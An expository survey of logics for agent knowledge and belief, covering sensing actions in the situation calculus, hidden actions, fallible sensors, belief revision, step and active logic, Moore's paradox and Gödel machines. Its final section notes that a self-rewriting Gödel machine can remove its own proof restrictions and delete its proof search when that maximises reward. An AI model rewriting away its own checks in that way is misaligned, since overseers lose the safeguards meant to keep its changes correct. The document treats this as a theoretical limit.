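Someone may be able to turn the dial of a safe but unable to open it because they don't know the combination. Moore wanted a computer to reason about cases like this, and about how people find out what they need to know. He described an agent's knowledge by the situations compatible with it. For example, the agent knows that the back door is open if it is open in every situation that, as far as the agent can tell, might be the real one.

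An ordinary action, such as shutting the back door, replaces each of these situations with the one that would result from taking that action in it. A sensing action does this too, but also removes every situation in which the sensor would have given a different reading.

One of Moore's examples was a litmus test. An agent does not know whether a liquid is acid or alkaline, so it dips litmus paper in and sees the paper turn red. The paper would be blue in every possible situation where the liquid was alkaline, so the agent rules those situations out and knows that the liquid is acid. To draw this conclusion, it has to know that the test took place, because someone who just finds red paper on a table learns nothing about the liquid.

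Scherl and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge, action, and the frame problem*, combined this account with Reiter's solution, continuing work that they had begun in 1993. They treated the agent's possibilities as one more fluent. Let K(s′, s) mean that in situation s, the agent considers s′ possible. Let Poss(a, s) mean that action a is possible in s, and let SR(a, s) be the result that the sensor returns when the agent does a in s. For an ordinary action, SR is the same constant everywhere. For one agent doing one action at a time, the rule is:

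K(s″, do(a, s)) ↔ there is a situation s′ such that

- s″ = do(a, s′),
- K(s′, s),
- Poss(a, s′), and
- SR(a, s′) = SR(a, s).

So s″ is a possibility after the action if it comes from doing the same action in an old possibility s′, where the action could have happened and would have given the same sensor result.

### Two doors

Suppose the front door of the store is shut and the back door is open. The robot knows only that at least one is open. It pushes the back door shut, which has no effect if the door is already shut, and then checks the front door with an accurate sensor.

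| Possibility at the start | After shutting the back door | After the sensor reports "front door shut" |
|---|---|---|
| Both open | Front open, back shut | dropped |
| Front open, back shut | Front open, back shut | dropped |
| Front shut, back open (the real one) | Both shut | Both shut |

After the first action the robot knows that the back door is shut, because it is shut in all three possibilities. It doesn't yet know whether the front door is shut. The first two possibilities now agree about both doors but remain distinct because their histories differ. After the check only one history is left, and the robot knows that both doors are shut. It also knows that the back door was open at the start, although it never looked, because at least one door was open then and the front one wasn't.

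### Why whatever the agent knows is true

The real situation stayed in the table throughout, and we can prove by induction that it always will. Assume that the agent considers the real initial situation possible, that is, K(S0, S0).

- Base case: K(S0, S0) holds by assumption.
- Induction step: suppose K(s, s) holds for the real situation s, and the agent now does a. To show that do(a, s) is among the new possibilities, take s itself as the s′ in the rule. Then do(a, s) is the result of doing a in s′. K(s′, s) is the induction hypothesis. Poss(a, s′) holds because the agent really did a. SR(a, s′) equals SR(a, s) because they are the same thing.
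- Conclusion: K(s, s) holds for every situation s that the agent actually reaches.

If the agent knows something in s, it is true in every situation that the agent considers possible. Since s is one of those situations, what the agent knows is true in s.

*Asynchronous Knowledge with Hidden Actions in the Situation Calculus* (Kelly and Pearce, 2015) describes a more general version as one of Scherl and Levesque's fundamental results. If the agent considers each initial situation possible when in it, the same holds for every later situation. The induction is over situations instead of numbers, so it needs its own axiom: any property that holds of all initial situations, and passes from each situation to its successors, holds of every situation. This axiom is *second-order* because it covers all properties at once, unlike the induction axioms of Peano arithmetic.

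*Formalizing sensing actions* (Son and Baral, 2001) gives a simpler picture, pairing the real state of the world with the set of states the agent considers possible. The pair is *grounded* if the set contains the real state. Groundedness is the invariant in the proof.

### Possible situations and stored sentences

Unlike the induction about the belief pool, this one has no case for inference, because an agent in Moore's sense never infers anything. If two sentences are true in all its possible situations, so is everything that follows from them, and the agent already knows it. It therefore knows every theorem of logic from the start. Moore's account describes what the agent's information implies, and a real program would still have to work out those implications.

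One method is *regression*, which rewrites a question about the situation after ten actions as an equivalent question about the situation after nine, and so on back to the start. A theorem prover then answers the question about the initial situation. Its answers can be trusted only if its rules are sound, so the designer still needs the older argument about rules of inference. The rewritten question can also grow exponentially.

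Storing every possibility is seldom practical. Ten fluents that are each true or false give 1,024 possible states, and the agent's knowledge could be any set of those states, so there are 2 to the power of 1,024 sets. Son and Baral developed approximations with about 3ⁿ states for n fluents, or 59,049 for ten, and proved them sound. A related approach, which Kelly and Pearce discuss, stores only whether the agent knows each fluent to be true or knows it to be false. Such an agent can't represent that at least one door is open unless it knows which one. It therefore misses some true conclusions, but it doesn't reach any false ones. The robot in the table, for example, would still have learned that both doors were shut, but not that the back door had been open.

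### Wrong descriptions of sensors and actions

The sensing part of the proof compares SR(a, s) with itself, so it can't fail. But the designer's description of the sensor can be wrong. Suppose the front door's sensor has jammed and returns "open" when the door is shut. The robot still updates using the designer's axiom, under which the sensor returns "open" exactly when the door is open. It drops the last row of the table, which is the real one, keeps the other two, and now "knows" that the front door is open.

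The robot cannot recover by sensing again, because the rule builds new possibilities only from old ones. If a second, working sensor reports that the front door is shut, the robot drops the remaining two rows and has no possibilities left. Every sentence is then vacuously true in all possibilities, so by the definition the robot knows every sentence, including contradictions.

The theorem is still correct. It covers every structure in which the axioms are true, and a store with a jammed sensor isn't one of them. The designer could repair the description by adding a fluent for "the sensor is jammed" and making SR depend on it. If the robot starts out unsure whether the sensor is jammed, the real situation stays among those it considers possible, but it can then conclude from a report of "open" only that the door is open or the sensor is jammed.

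The axioms for actions can fail in the same way. If the latch on the back door is broken, the robot may push the door and then consider only situations in which it is shut, while the real door swings open. An axiom can also be wrong because it leaves something out. The robot's fan may sometimes blow the back door open, when the designer listed only pushing and pulling. Bacchus and colleagues add that a general law about the domain can also make the list of effects incomplete. If a designer states that no two blocks can each be on top of the other, putting one block on another may have consequences missing from the list.

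Moore knew that real actions are unreliable. He thought that an agent probably learns something unpredictable from every physical action, but that planners should treat many actions as predictable to keep the problem manageable.

### Actions that the agent does not notice

Scherl and Levesque's rule also requires the agent to update its possibilities after every action, whoever performs it. If a driver opens the front door while the robot is elsewhere, the robot makes no update, so its possibilities are still those of the previous situation, and "the front door is shut" may now be false.

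Kelly and Pearce replaced the actions in the rule with the agent's observations. An action may produce one observation, several or none. The agent's *view* of a situation is the list of observations it has made so far, with no entry for actions that produced none. The agent considers s′ possible in s if every action in s′ was possible when it happened, the agent's view is the same in s and s′, and the agent considered the starting point of s′ possible at the starting point of s.

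This definition makes it easy to show that the real situation is always one the agent considers possible. The actions that really happened were possible, the real situation matches itself in what the agent observes, and by assumption the agent considered the real starting point possible. So whatever the agent knows is true, even if the agent misses most of what happens around it. When every agent observes every action, the account gives the same results as Scherl and Levesque's.

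The drawback is that the agent knows less. To know that a door is shut now, it has to rule out every sequence of unseen actions, however long, that could have opened it. Suppose a driver can silently unlock the back door, and can silently open it once it is unlocked. The robot has just seen that the door is shut and locked. The driver could not open it in one unseen action, but could in two, by unlocking it first. So the robot has to check more than one action ahead, and more than two if the door has two locks.

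To cover sequences of every length, earlier accounts needed the second-order induction axiom, and their only procedure for answering questions was general theorem proving in second-order logic. Kelly and Pearce instead calculate a *persistence condition*, which holds when a fact is true and will stay true for as long as the agent observes nothing. The calculation starts with the fact itself and strengthens it repeatedly:

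1. The door is shut.
2. The door is shut, and no single unseen action would open it. This comes to "the door is shut and locked".
3. Condition 2 holds, and no single unseen action would make it false. But the driver can always unlock the door, so this is never true.

Further rounds change nothing, so the calculation stops. The robot can't know that the door is shut unless it keeps watching. If the driver has no key, condition 2 is already stable, because no unseen action can affect a locked door. The robot can then lock the door, leave and still know that it is shut.

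Kelly and Pearce sum up the condition for knowing a fact φ as "if φ were to become false, I would notice". In their main example, two hunters, Ann and Bob, look for a wumpus in a dungeon. They can observe each other's actions only from the same room or an adjacent one, but the wumpus screams when shot, and the scream can be heard throughout the dungeon. If shooting is the only way to kill it, Ann can know that the wumpus is alive without seeing it, because she would have heard it die. But once Bob is out of earshot, she can soon no longer know which room he is in.

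Yves Lespérance and colleagues had proposed a rule for hidden actions that inserted them before the agent's latest action instead of after it. Kelly and Pearce found that this rule wrongly allowed an agent's knowledge to change when someone else did something the agent had not noticed.

Their own method also has limits. The calculation always settles if the domain is finite, but otherwise it may never settle. The designer also has to list the actions that other agents might take. If a cleaner has a key the designer doesn't know about, the robot will wrongly conclude that the locked door is still shut.

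### Sensors that are slightly wrong

Bacchus and colleagues allowed for errors by separating what a sensor displays from what is true. Their robot moves along a line and measures its position. The action sense(x, y) means that the display shows x while the true position is y. The robot sees x but not y, so it can't distinguish sense(3.1, 3.0) from sense(3.1, 2.9). After a reading of 3.1, the robot believes it could be at any position where the sensor could have shown 3.1.

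If the error is never more than a fixed amount c, a robot that reads x knows that its position is between x − c and x + c. The proof that knowledge is true still works, since what really happened is always indistinguishable from itself, and so the robot never rules out its real position. But this depends on the bound being correct. If c = 2 and a single reading is off by 2.5, the robot permanently rules out its real position.

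The robot's movements can be inexact in the same way. A move that may miss its intended distance by up to b widens the range of positions the robot considers possible by b on either side. Readings narrow the range again.

A fixed bound also wastes information. Suppose c is 2 and the robot takes many readings, all between 2.8 and 3.1. It knows only that its position is between 1.1 and 4.8, and more readings of 3 will not narrow this range, even though the true position is very probably near 3.

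Bacchus and colleagues therefore gave each possible situation a weight. The robot's *degree of belief* in a sentence is the total weight of the possible situations where it is true, divided by the total weight of all possible situations. After each action, the robot multiplies each situation's weight by the likelihood of the action's outcome in that situation. For example, suppose a robot starts with equal weights on "open" and "shut" for a door, and its door sensor is right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors. One report of "open" raises its degree of belief that the door is open to 0.99, and a second raises it to about 0.9999.

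An update must use the likelihood of the report, not just of the fact reported. In another of their examples, a room may or may not contain a book, and its light may be on or off. The agent considers the four combinations equally likely, and its sensor can detect a book only when the light is on. If it detects one, the light must be on. But a designer who updates only on "there is a book in the room" will assign a probability of one half to the light being on.

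A small part of the old guarantee still holds. Any sentence the agent believes to degree exactly 1 is true, provided the real situation starts with a positive weight and nothing happens that the model counts as impossible. The real situation's weight is then always a product of positive numbers, so it never falls to zero. But in the examples where errors follow a bell curve, no reading is impossible at any position, so readings alone never raise a belief about position to 1. The robot has to act on beliefs of degree 0.99 or 0.9999, and some of those will be false. How these errors add up over a long run is a separate problem.

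### Agents that change their minds

Under Scherl and Levesque's rule, an agent that discovers a mistake is left with no possibilities. In *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues avoided this by ranking the possibilities by plausibility. The agent *believes* whatever is true in the most plausible ones. If a sensor report rules out all of these, the agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones that remain.

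In their example, an agent can walk between two rooms, each with a light. Its sensors detect whether it is in room 1 and whether the light is on in its current room. The agent is actually in room 2, and both lights are on. At first, it considers it most plausible that it is in room 1 with the light off. The second most plausible case is that it is in room 1 with the light on. The third is that it is in room 2 with that room's light on, whether the other light is on or off.

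| Action | Sensor report | What the agent then believes | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | none | It is in room 1, and the light there is off | Both |
| Checks the light | on | It is in room 1, and the light there is on | Its location |
| Checks the room | not room 1 | It is in room 2; no view about the light in room 1 | None |
| Walks to the other room | none | It is in room 1; no view about the light there | None |
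| Checks the light | on | It is in room 1, and the light there is on | None |

The first report is accurate, but the agent forms a belief from it that is true only by luck. The agent now correctly believes that the light in room 1 is on, but its sensor was measuring the light in room 2. When the agent learns where it is, it drops this true belief along with the false one about its location. A series of accurate reports can therefore cause an agent to lose some of its true beliefs.

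An agent's beliefs can therefore be false even when its sensors are accurate. Shapiro and colleagues prove that the agent will believe what its sensor has just reported, and that its beliefs will stay consistent as long as some possibility on its list agrees with the report. They also show that the agent can recognise that it used to be wrong. If the real situation is on the list, however far down, accurate sensors will never remove it, so anything true in every possibility on the list is true in reality. If the real situation is not on the list, the agent may run out of possibilities and believe everything, and no later action can correct this.

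*Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes* (Klassen, 2021) extends the ranking to the effects of actions and to what else has been happening in the environment. A robot with this kind of ranking could give up its belief that pushing the back door shuts it, which it could not do if that belief were an axiom.

*Projection of Belief in the Presence of Nondeterministic Actions and Fallible Sensing* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2022) allows the sensors to fail as well. It returns to Moore's litmus test, but now the test strip may be plain white paper. Each departure from the expected course of events carries a penalty, and the agent believes whatever is true in the histories with the lowest total penalty. The agent expects litmus paper, so plain paper carries a penalty of 1. It expects its colour sensor to work, so a false report that the paper is white carries a penalty of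 2. It has no opinion about whether the liquid is acid.

The agent dips the paper, and the sensor reports that it is still white. If the paper is plain and the sensor is working, the total penalty is 1. If the paper is litmus and has changed colour, the sensor must be wrong, and the penalty is 2. The agent concludes that the paper is plain, which is true in the example. But this conclusion depends on the penalties the designer chose. If the penalty had been 2 for plain paper and 1 for a false report, the agent would have concluded that the sensor was wrong and gone on believing that it had litmus paper.

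If the designer has allowed for the kind of failure that occurs, a faulty report counts against the real history but does not remove it, and later reports can still restore it to first place. However, very little is true in every remaining history. After the report of white paper, six histories remain, including all four original combinations of acid or alkaline liquid and litmus or plain paper. By Scherl and Levesque's definition of knowledge, the agent has therefore learned nothing about the liquid or the paper from the test.

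## From 1990: reasoning that takes time, and beliefs about now

Agents in the situation calculus immediately know everything that follows from their knowledge, but a real program needs time to work it out, and the present moves on while it does. This delay didn't affect the cold-store robot's conclusion about the room, because the conclusion named the step it was about. But a conclusion about the present can be out of date by the time it reaches the pool.

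### Step logic

In *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) developed *step logic* for agents whose reasoning takes time. Step logic describes what the agent believes at each step, whereas logicians usually ask whether a theory eventually proves a sentence. An *observation function* gives the finite set of sentences that enter the agent's pool of beliefs from outside at each step. An *inference function* takes the history of pools and observations so far and returns the next pool.

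The pool is empty at step 0, and each new pool contains only what some rule puts there. The cold-store robot kept all its beliefs by default, but in step logic a belief disappears unless a rule carries it forward. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's main system uses these rules:

| Rule | Condition at step i | What the pool contains at step i+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | none | Now(i+1), meaning "it is now step i+1" |
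| Observation | none | whatever the observation function gives for step i+1 |
| Modus ponens (two versions) | the pool contains A and "if A then B" | B |
| Negative introspection | A occurs inside some belief but is not itself a belief | "I did not believe A at step i" |
| Contradiction | the pool contains A and "not A" | a record that A and "not A" clashed at step i |
| Inheritance | the pool contains A | A, unless A is a clock sentence or half of a clash that the agent has just recorded |

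Negative introspection works with a delay of one step. The agent can note that it did not believe A one step earlier, but not that it does not believe A now, because adding a note about its current beliefs would change those beliefs.

### Conclusions that arrive late

Suppose a robot expects a delivery at step 8. At step 5 its pool contains Now(5) and Countdown, the true general belief that whenever it is now step t, 8 − t steps remain before the delivery.

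| Step | Clock sentence | What the robot has concluded so far | Steps that really remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Now(5) | nothing | 3 |
| 6 | Now(6) | "3 steps remain" | 2 |
| 7 | Now(7) | "3 steps remain", "2 steps remain" | 1 |

The clock sentence is always right, because the clock rule supplies a new one at each step and the inheritance rule drops the old one. But every conclusion the robot draws is a step out of date when it enters the pool, which makes it false. At step 5, for example, the robot applies modus ponens to two true beliefs and gets "3 steps remain". That is true then, but the conclusion doesn't enter the pool until step 6, when it is false.

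Modus ponens is sound in the ordinary sense that whenever its premises are true, its conclusion is true at the same moment. The induction on the belief pool instead needs rules whose conclusions are true at step u+1 whenever their premises are true at step u. The two standards are the same for sentences whose truth never changes, but they differ for sentences like "3 steps remain".

A designer could replace Countdown with a special rule that allows for the delay, so that Now(5) leads to "2 steps remain", which would be true when it arrives at step 6. But if that conclusion took one more inference to reach, it would arrive at step 7 and be false. Even if it arrives on time, the inheritance rule will carry it into step 7, where it is false, because the rule excludes only clock sentences and recorded clashes. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis acknowledged that they needed a stronger restriction on what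 an agent may inherit, and that it was not obvious what that restriction should be.

They met a version of this problem in an example from Robert Moore. A man reasons that he has no brother, because he would know if he had one. In step logic his principle becomes "For every x, if it is now step x and I did not believe at step x−1 that I have a brother, then I have no brother." Suppose he learns at step 5 that his parents have two sons and that, if they do, he has a brother.

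- Step 6: he concludes that he has a brother. He also notes that at step 5 he did not believe this.
- Step 7: from that note and his principle, he concludes that he has no brother.
- Step 8: he records the clash.
- Step 9: he inherits neither belief, but he derives "I have a brother" again from what he learned about his parents.

The belief "I have no brother" does not return, because to derive it he would have to note again that one step earlier he did not believe he had a brother. He held a false belief for two steps because his principle was false at step 6, when he had only just learned about his brother.

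Now suppose he had worded the principle differently: "For every x, if it is now step x, then if I did not believe at step x−1 that I have a brother, I have no brother." Ordinary logic treats the two wordings as equivalent. But with the new one, he can use Now(6) to conclude "if I did not believe at step 5 that I have a brother, I have no brother". This conclusion contains no clock sentence, so he inherits it indefinitely, along with his note about step 5. He therefore keeps deriving that he has no brother, however often he records the clash. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis called this a *dangling time parameter*, because the 5 meant "a moment ago" at step 6 but stays fixed as the clock advances.

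They did prove one guarantee, by induction on steps. If every observation is a logical truth and none contains "Now", the agent's beliefs are consistent at every step. The proof constructs a structure for each step i, in which Now(j) is true only when j is i, and "I believed A at step j" is true exactly when the pool at step j contained A. It then shows that every belief in the pool at step i is true in that structure. A separate lemma covers sentences carried forward by showing that a sentence without "Now" has the same truth value in all the structures.

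An agent that observes only logical truths learns nothing about the world around it. But the proof requires only that observations be true in every structure, so the same argument would cover true reports about a world that never changes. The ban on "Now" is harder to relax. The proof shows that under this ban, the only belief at step i that contains "Now" is Now(i) itself, so the agent always knows the time but can't conclude anything from it. Countdown and both versions of the brother principle violate the ban.

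Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis also have a theorem labelled "Soundness", which is much weaker than its name suggests. It states that every belief is true in every "step-model", but their definition of a step-model already requires this. They warn that such a model reflects the agent's beliefs and may not match the external world.

### One agent in a static world

Step logic developed into *active logic*. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008) defined truth and consequence for it in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, assuming that there is only one agent and that nothing changes except its beliefs.

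They used two separate languages, one for the world and one for the agent. Sentences about the world combine basic sentences using "not" and "if … then". Sentences about the agent have the forms Now(t), Bel(A, t) and Contra(A, t), or are negations of these. Bel(A, t) means that the agent believed A at time t, and Contra(A, t) means that it believed both A and "not A" at time t.

A model likewise has two parts. One makes each basic sentence about the world true or false. The other depends on what the agent believed at time t, and settles which sentences about the agent are true at t+1:

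- Now(t+1) is true if the pool at t contained Now(t). No other clock sentence is true.
- Bel(A, t) is true if the pool at t contained A.
- Contra(A, t) is true if the pool at t contained both A and "not A".
- A Bel or Contra sentence about an earlier time is true if the pool at t contained it.

An inconsistent pool is a problem for the world part because no model makes all of it true, so in ordinary logic every sentence follows from it. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, Fred believes that John is happy, that John is from the Midwest, and that if John is from the Midwest then he is not happy. Fred hasn't put these beliefs together, so the world seems consistent to him. They represent this by supposing that he doesn't recognise two occurrences of "John is happy" as the same sentence. An *apperception function* numbers the occurrences of basic sentences, and occurrences with different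 numbers count as unrelated. Some numbering always makes the pool consistent, since one can give every occurrence its own number.

A set of sentences is then a *1-step active consequence* of the pool at time t if some numbering makes the pool consistent and meets two conditions. First, each world sentence in the set must follow by ordinary logic from the numbered pool, without using any sentence whose direct negation is also in the pool. Second, each sentence about the agent must be true in the model for t+1. A rule is sound in the new sense, or *a-sound*, if its conclusion is a 1-step active consequence of its premises.

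For world sentences, these definitions agree with ordinary logic whenever the premises are consistent and have not been renumbered. Classically sound rules therefore remain sound for consistent premises. True premises are always consistent, so if a designer can show that the agent's beliefs about a static world start out true, the original induction works for them unchanged. Clock sentences behave differently. Repeating a premise is always sound in ordinary logic, but repeating Now(t) at t+1 is unsound. Inferring "not Now(t)" from Now(t) is sound, although in ordinary logic no consistent sentence implies its own negation.

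The rule that derives anything from a contradiction is no longer sound. If the pool contains both "the door is open" and "the door is not open", the agent records the contradiction and stops using either sentence as a premise. Other rules can later reinstate one of them. Less obvious conflicts remain, such as the one between A, "if A then B" and "not B". From these the agent can infer B, by treating the B in "not B" as a different sentence. It can instead infer "if B then C" from "not B", by treating the two occurrences of A as different. It cannot infer both in the same step, because no single numbering allows both.

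This restriction also matters over several steps. In the earlier *On the reasoning of real-world agents*, Anderson and colleagues erased the numbers after every step. Johan Hovold showed that an agent could then infer "if B then C" at one step and C at the next, for any C. The 2008 definitions keep the numbers. For the designer's guarantee, this machinery is a second line of defence that limits the damage after a false belief has entered the pool.

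The restriction to a static world excludes fluents, which are statements whose truth can change over time. "The door is open" is then either always true or always false, so the agent can safely inherit it. Anderson and colleagues explain that a changing world is harder because the agent can usually infer from "it is raining at t" that it is raining at t+1, but will sometimes be wrong. The guess is still reasonable after five minutes but not after a day, while a belief about where a mountain is should last much longer. This is close to the frame problem.

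Separating the two languages also means that neither includes sentences that combine the clock with a fact about the world, such as "If it is now step 8, the delivery is here." The 2008 definitions therefore protect the agent in much the same way as the 1990 theorem, by preventing it from using the time to infer anything else.

### Sentences that become false when the agent believes them

Even in a static world, the agent's own pool changes, so a belief about the pool can become false.

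Suppose a vault is empty and the robot guarding it has no belief about whether it is. At step 5, a sensor that can examine both the vault and the robot's memory correctly reports, "The vault is empty and I do not believe it is." The robot stores the report at step 6 and infers its first half, so at step 7 the pool also contains "the vault is empty". The second half of the report is now false, although the inference was sound and the vault has not changed. On the possible-situations account, the report becomes false as soon as the robot learns it, because an agent that knows a conjunction already knows both halves.

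This is a version of *Moore's paradox*, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. A sentence like "It is raining and I do not believe that it is raining" can be true, but it would be absurd to assert. Wilson points out in *An Active Logic Approach to Moore’s Paradox* that the absurdity disappears if we change the person, as in "It is raining and Elizabeth does not believe that it is raining", or the tense, as in "It was raining and I did not believe that it was raining."

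No agent can know a sentence of this kind about itself. Van Benthem gives a short proof in *What One May Come to Know*. Suppose an agent knows "P, and I do not know P". Then it knows P, and it knows that it does not know P. Whatever it knows is true, so it does not know P, which is a contradiction. By the same reasoning, if every belief in an agent's belief pool is true and the agent splits conjunctions into their parts, it can't go on holding such a sentence. Rieger finds in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic* that the weakest logic of belief that excludes these sentences can be justified purely by the aim of avoiding false beliefs.

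Wilson treats the paradox as a temporary stage in a change of mind. An agent starts with the belief "I do not believe A" and then observes A. One step later, its pool contains A, "I believe A" and "I do not believe A". It then records the clash between the last two and keeps "I believe A", because the observation is more recent. Wilson concedes that the rules in this example were chosen to produce the paradox. Still, the inheritance rule alone is enough to break the invariant, since it carries "I do not believe A" into a step where it is false, and the agent repairs its pool only afterwards.

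An announcement can have the same effect on its hearer. Jaakko Hintikka observed in 1962 that telling someone "P is true but you do not know it" makes the statement false. Holliday and Icard (2010), in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, call a sentence *successful* if it always stays true when an agent learns it, and *self-refuting* if it never does. An agent learns a sentence by ruling out every possibility in which it is false. In the vault example, the agent considers two possibilities, that the vault is empty and that it is full. "The vault is empty and you do not know it" is true if the vault is empty and false if it is full. Learning the sentence rules out the full vault, so the agent now knows that the vault is empty, which makes the sentence false.

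Van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2006), in *The Secret of My Success*, used unsuccessful announcements to explain phenomena in information systems and philosophical puzzles. One such puzzle is the surprise examination, in which a teacher tells pupils that they will have an exam next week on a day they won't know beforehand. Gerbrandy (2007), in *The surprise examination in dynamic epistemic logic*, shows that the puzzle arises largely because a sentence can stop being true when people learn it. When only one day is left, the announcement amounts to "the exam is tomorrow and you do not know it".

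Holliday and Icard prove that for a single agent with full insight into its own beliefs, every unsuccessful sentence is a Moore-type sentence, though the resemblance may be hard to see. Some sentences are unsuccessful only in certain circumstances. "The vault is empty, and for all you know the guard is on duty" usually stays true after the agent learns it. But suppose the agent already knows that the guard is on duty only when the vault is full. When it learns that the vault is empty, it can infer that the guard is off duty, so the second half of the sentence becomes false. With several agents, or one without this insight, other kinds of sentences can also be unsuccessful.

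Admitting only successful sentences to the pool isn't enough to keep it true. "The vault is empty" and "you do not know that the vault is empty" are both successful, the second because hearing it alone doesn't reveal what is in the vault. But an agent that stores the second sentence and later learns the first ends up with a false belief.

The inheritance rule needs sentences that stay true whatever else the agent learns. Holliday and Icard cite a theorem, proved independently by van Benthem and Visser, that this holds for any sentence built with "and" and "or" from plain facts, their negations and claims that the agent knows something. The theorem doesn't cover claims of ignorance. So in a static world, an agent that never forgets could safely inherit facts and claims about what it knows, as long as it dropped undated claims about what it doesn't know.

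### Dating every sentence

Dated sentences solved the problem of the door that a driver pulled shut, and they help here too. The vault sensor could report, "The vault is empty at step 5, and at step 5 my pool does not contain 'the vault is empty at step 5'." The robot can store this at step 6, infer the first half at step 7, and keep the whole report forever without error. This works for the same reason as Wilson's change to the past tense. The countdown is also safe if the robot concludes "at step 5, 3 steps remained". These dated conclusions are still true when the robot reaches them late, so the rules again need only ordinary soundness.

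A date alone is not always enough to keep a belief true, however, because storing the belief can make it false. For example, the robot might store this report at step 6: "The vault is empty at step 5, and my pool at step 7 will not contain 'the vault is empty at step 5'." The report may well be true if the robot never receives it, but a robot that stores it will infer the first half by step 7 and make the second half false. To avoid this, the designer can require that any claim about the pool concern a step before the one at which the claim enters. Step logic's delayed introspection already satisfies this requirement, and so do Bel and Contra under the rules of active logic. The requirement prevents the robot from making predictions about its own beliefs unless the designer proves separately that the predictions will come true.

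With both precautions, each sentence's truth is settled before the robot stores it and never changes afterwards. The induction's case for sentences already in the pool therefore holds, and the designer can treat the whole history of the world as one fixed environment, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did in 2013.

But the robot also has to open the door when the delivery arrives. "The delivery comes at step 8" is true at steps 7, 8 and 9, so that belief alone can't prompt the robot to act at the right moment. "At step 8, it is step 8" doesn't help either, because it is always true. If every belief has a date, the robot needs something else to connect those dates to the present.

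Active logic provides this by keeping Now(t) in the pool and replacing it at every step. The induction then needs a separate case for the clock, and the designer has to ensure that anything the robot infers from the clock either has a date or is removed before it becomes false. The robot must also allow for the time its reasoning takes. If deciding to open the door takes one step, it has to start from Now(7).

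The alternative is to keep the present time outside the pool. Anderson and colleagues describe a robot, Cassie, that does this with a variable called NOW, which an external process updates whenever Cassie acts or reasons. A similar design for the cold store would compare the dates in the pool with a counter. The pool could then contain only permanent truths, but the proof about the pool would not cover the counter. If the counter ran slow, the robot would open the door late even though all its beliefs were true.

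Dating everything also makes more work. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis chose to date only introspections, contradictions and clock readings, because an ordinary fact is harder to carry forward once it has a date. A robot that believes "the door is shut at step 5" has to infer that it is shut at step 6, then at step 7, and each of these new claims could be false. Dated notes accumulate, too. In step logic, the agent adds a note at every step for each sentence it has considered but does not believe. The University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* suggests a time step of about a tenth of a second. At that rate, one such sentence would produce 864,000 notes a day. Anderson and colleagues' software moves old beliefs out of active memory into a searchable log.

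Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis designed step logic with a harder case in mind, which they did not solve in 1990. Nell is tied to a railway track, and Dudley has to work out how to save her before the train arrives. Every second he spends planning leaves one less for carrying out the plan, so he has to notice when a plan has become too slow to use. He can't tell this from dated beliefs alone, because "the train reaches Nell at step 900" is still true at step 901.

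## 2003 to 2013: a designer's proof that a new agent's beliefs will stay true

Dudley's plans can expire while he is still working on them, and so can a program's plans to change itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, handled this by specifying a time in every plan. A *Gödel machine* works at some task while it searches for proofs about its own code. When it proves that a particular rewrite at time step t would earn more reward than continuing to search, it compares t with a clock that the hardware advances at every step. If too little time is left, it drops the plan. Otherwise it waits until t and makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of its software, including the proof search.

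### What the Gödel machine takes for granted

A Gödel machine has six instructions for working on a proof, three of which add a line. One adds an axiom, one applies a rule such as modus ponens to two earlier lines, and one, called *state2theorem*, reads part of the machine's memory and adds a dated sentence about what it found. The other three delete a line, select a rewrite to consider, and check whether the last line justifies that rewrite. Schmidhuber points out that these instructions can't put an incorrect line into a proof. The reasoning is the same as in the induction on the belief pool, with cases for starting beliefs, inference and sensing.

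The sensing instruction accounts for the time it takes to run when it dates a sentence. If the machine calls it at step 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9 of its memory, and checking the bits and reading the clock takes 5,555 steps, it may add the sentence "bits 6 to 9 are 1001 at step 7,775,555". It first checks whether the bits could change while it reads them, and if so it adds nothing. This means the machine can't read its instruction pointer this way, because reading keeps changing the pointer.

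This instruction adds only sentences about the machine's own memory. To conclude anything about a door, the machine needs axioms that connect its memory to the door. Schmidhuber gives it *hardware axioms*, which describe how each step changes the memory, and *environment axioms*, which restrict how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs. One hardware axiom in the paper is that a 64-bit instruction pointer goes up by 1 at each step unless it overflows or the program jumps elsewhere.

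Schmidhuber's main theorem is that each rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has a higher expected reward than waiting for the search to find another one. The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, and consistent axioms can be false. Suppose the hardware axioms imply that the processor never skips an instruction, but the real processor sometimes does when it gets hot. The machine has been storing every sensor reading twice and comparing the copies. It proves that the comparison wastes time, and removes it. The proof is valid and the axioms are consistent, but the machine now misses errors it used to catch. The proof guarantees a real improvement only if the axioms about the hardware and the environment are true.

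Schmidhuber recognised that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggested a version of the machine whose theorems hold only with some probability. Someone must still supply the probabilities. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that if an agent's goal concerns the environment, its proofs about that goal depend on arbitrary assumptions about how likely each observation is.

The theorem is also about reward, and true beliefs are only a means to it. The restriction to six instructions protects the proofs made before a rewrite, but the rewrite can remove the restriction. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment that rewards the machine for repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In that environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof search.

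Proofs of improvement are hard to find, and some later systems do without them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, described in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), rewrites coding agents, keeps an archive of the rewritten agents, and judges them by their benchmark scores. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical certificate that limits the risk of accepting a harmful change over the whole series of changes.

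The system in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) still requires a proof. It lets a program change the interpreter that runs it only if the change comes with a machine-checked proof that everything the interpreter could already evaluate will give the same result. It accepts a change that makes the expression (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, evaluate to 24, and it refuses one that would double every numerical result.

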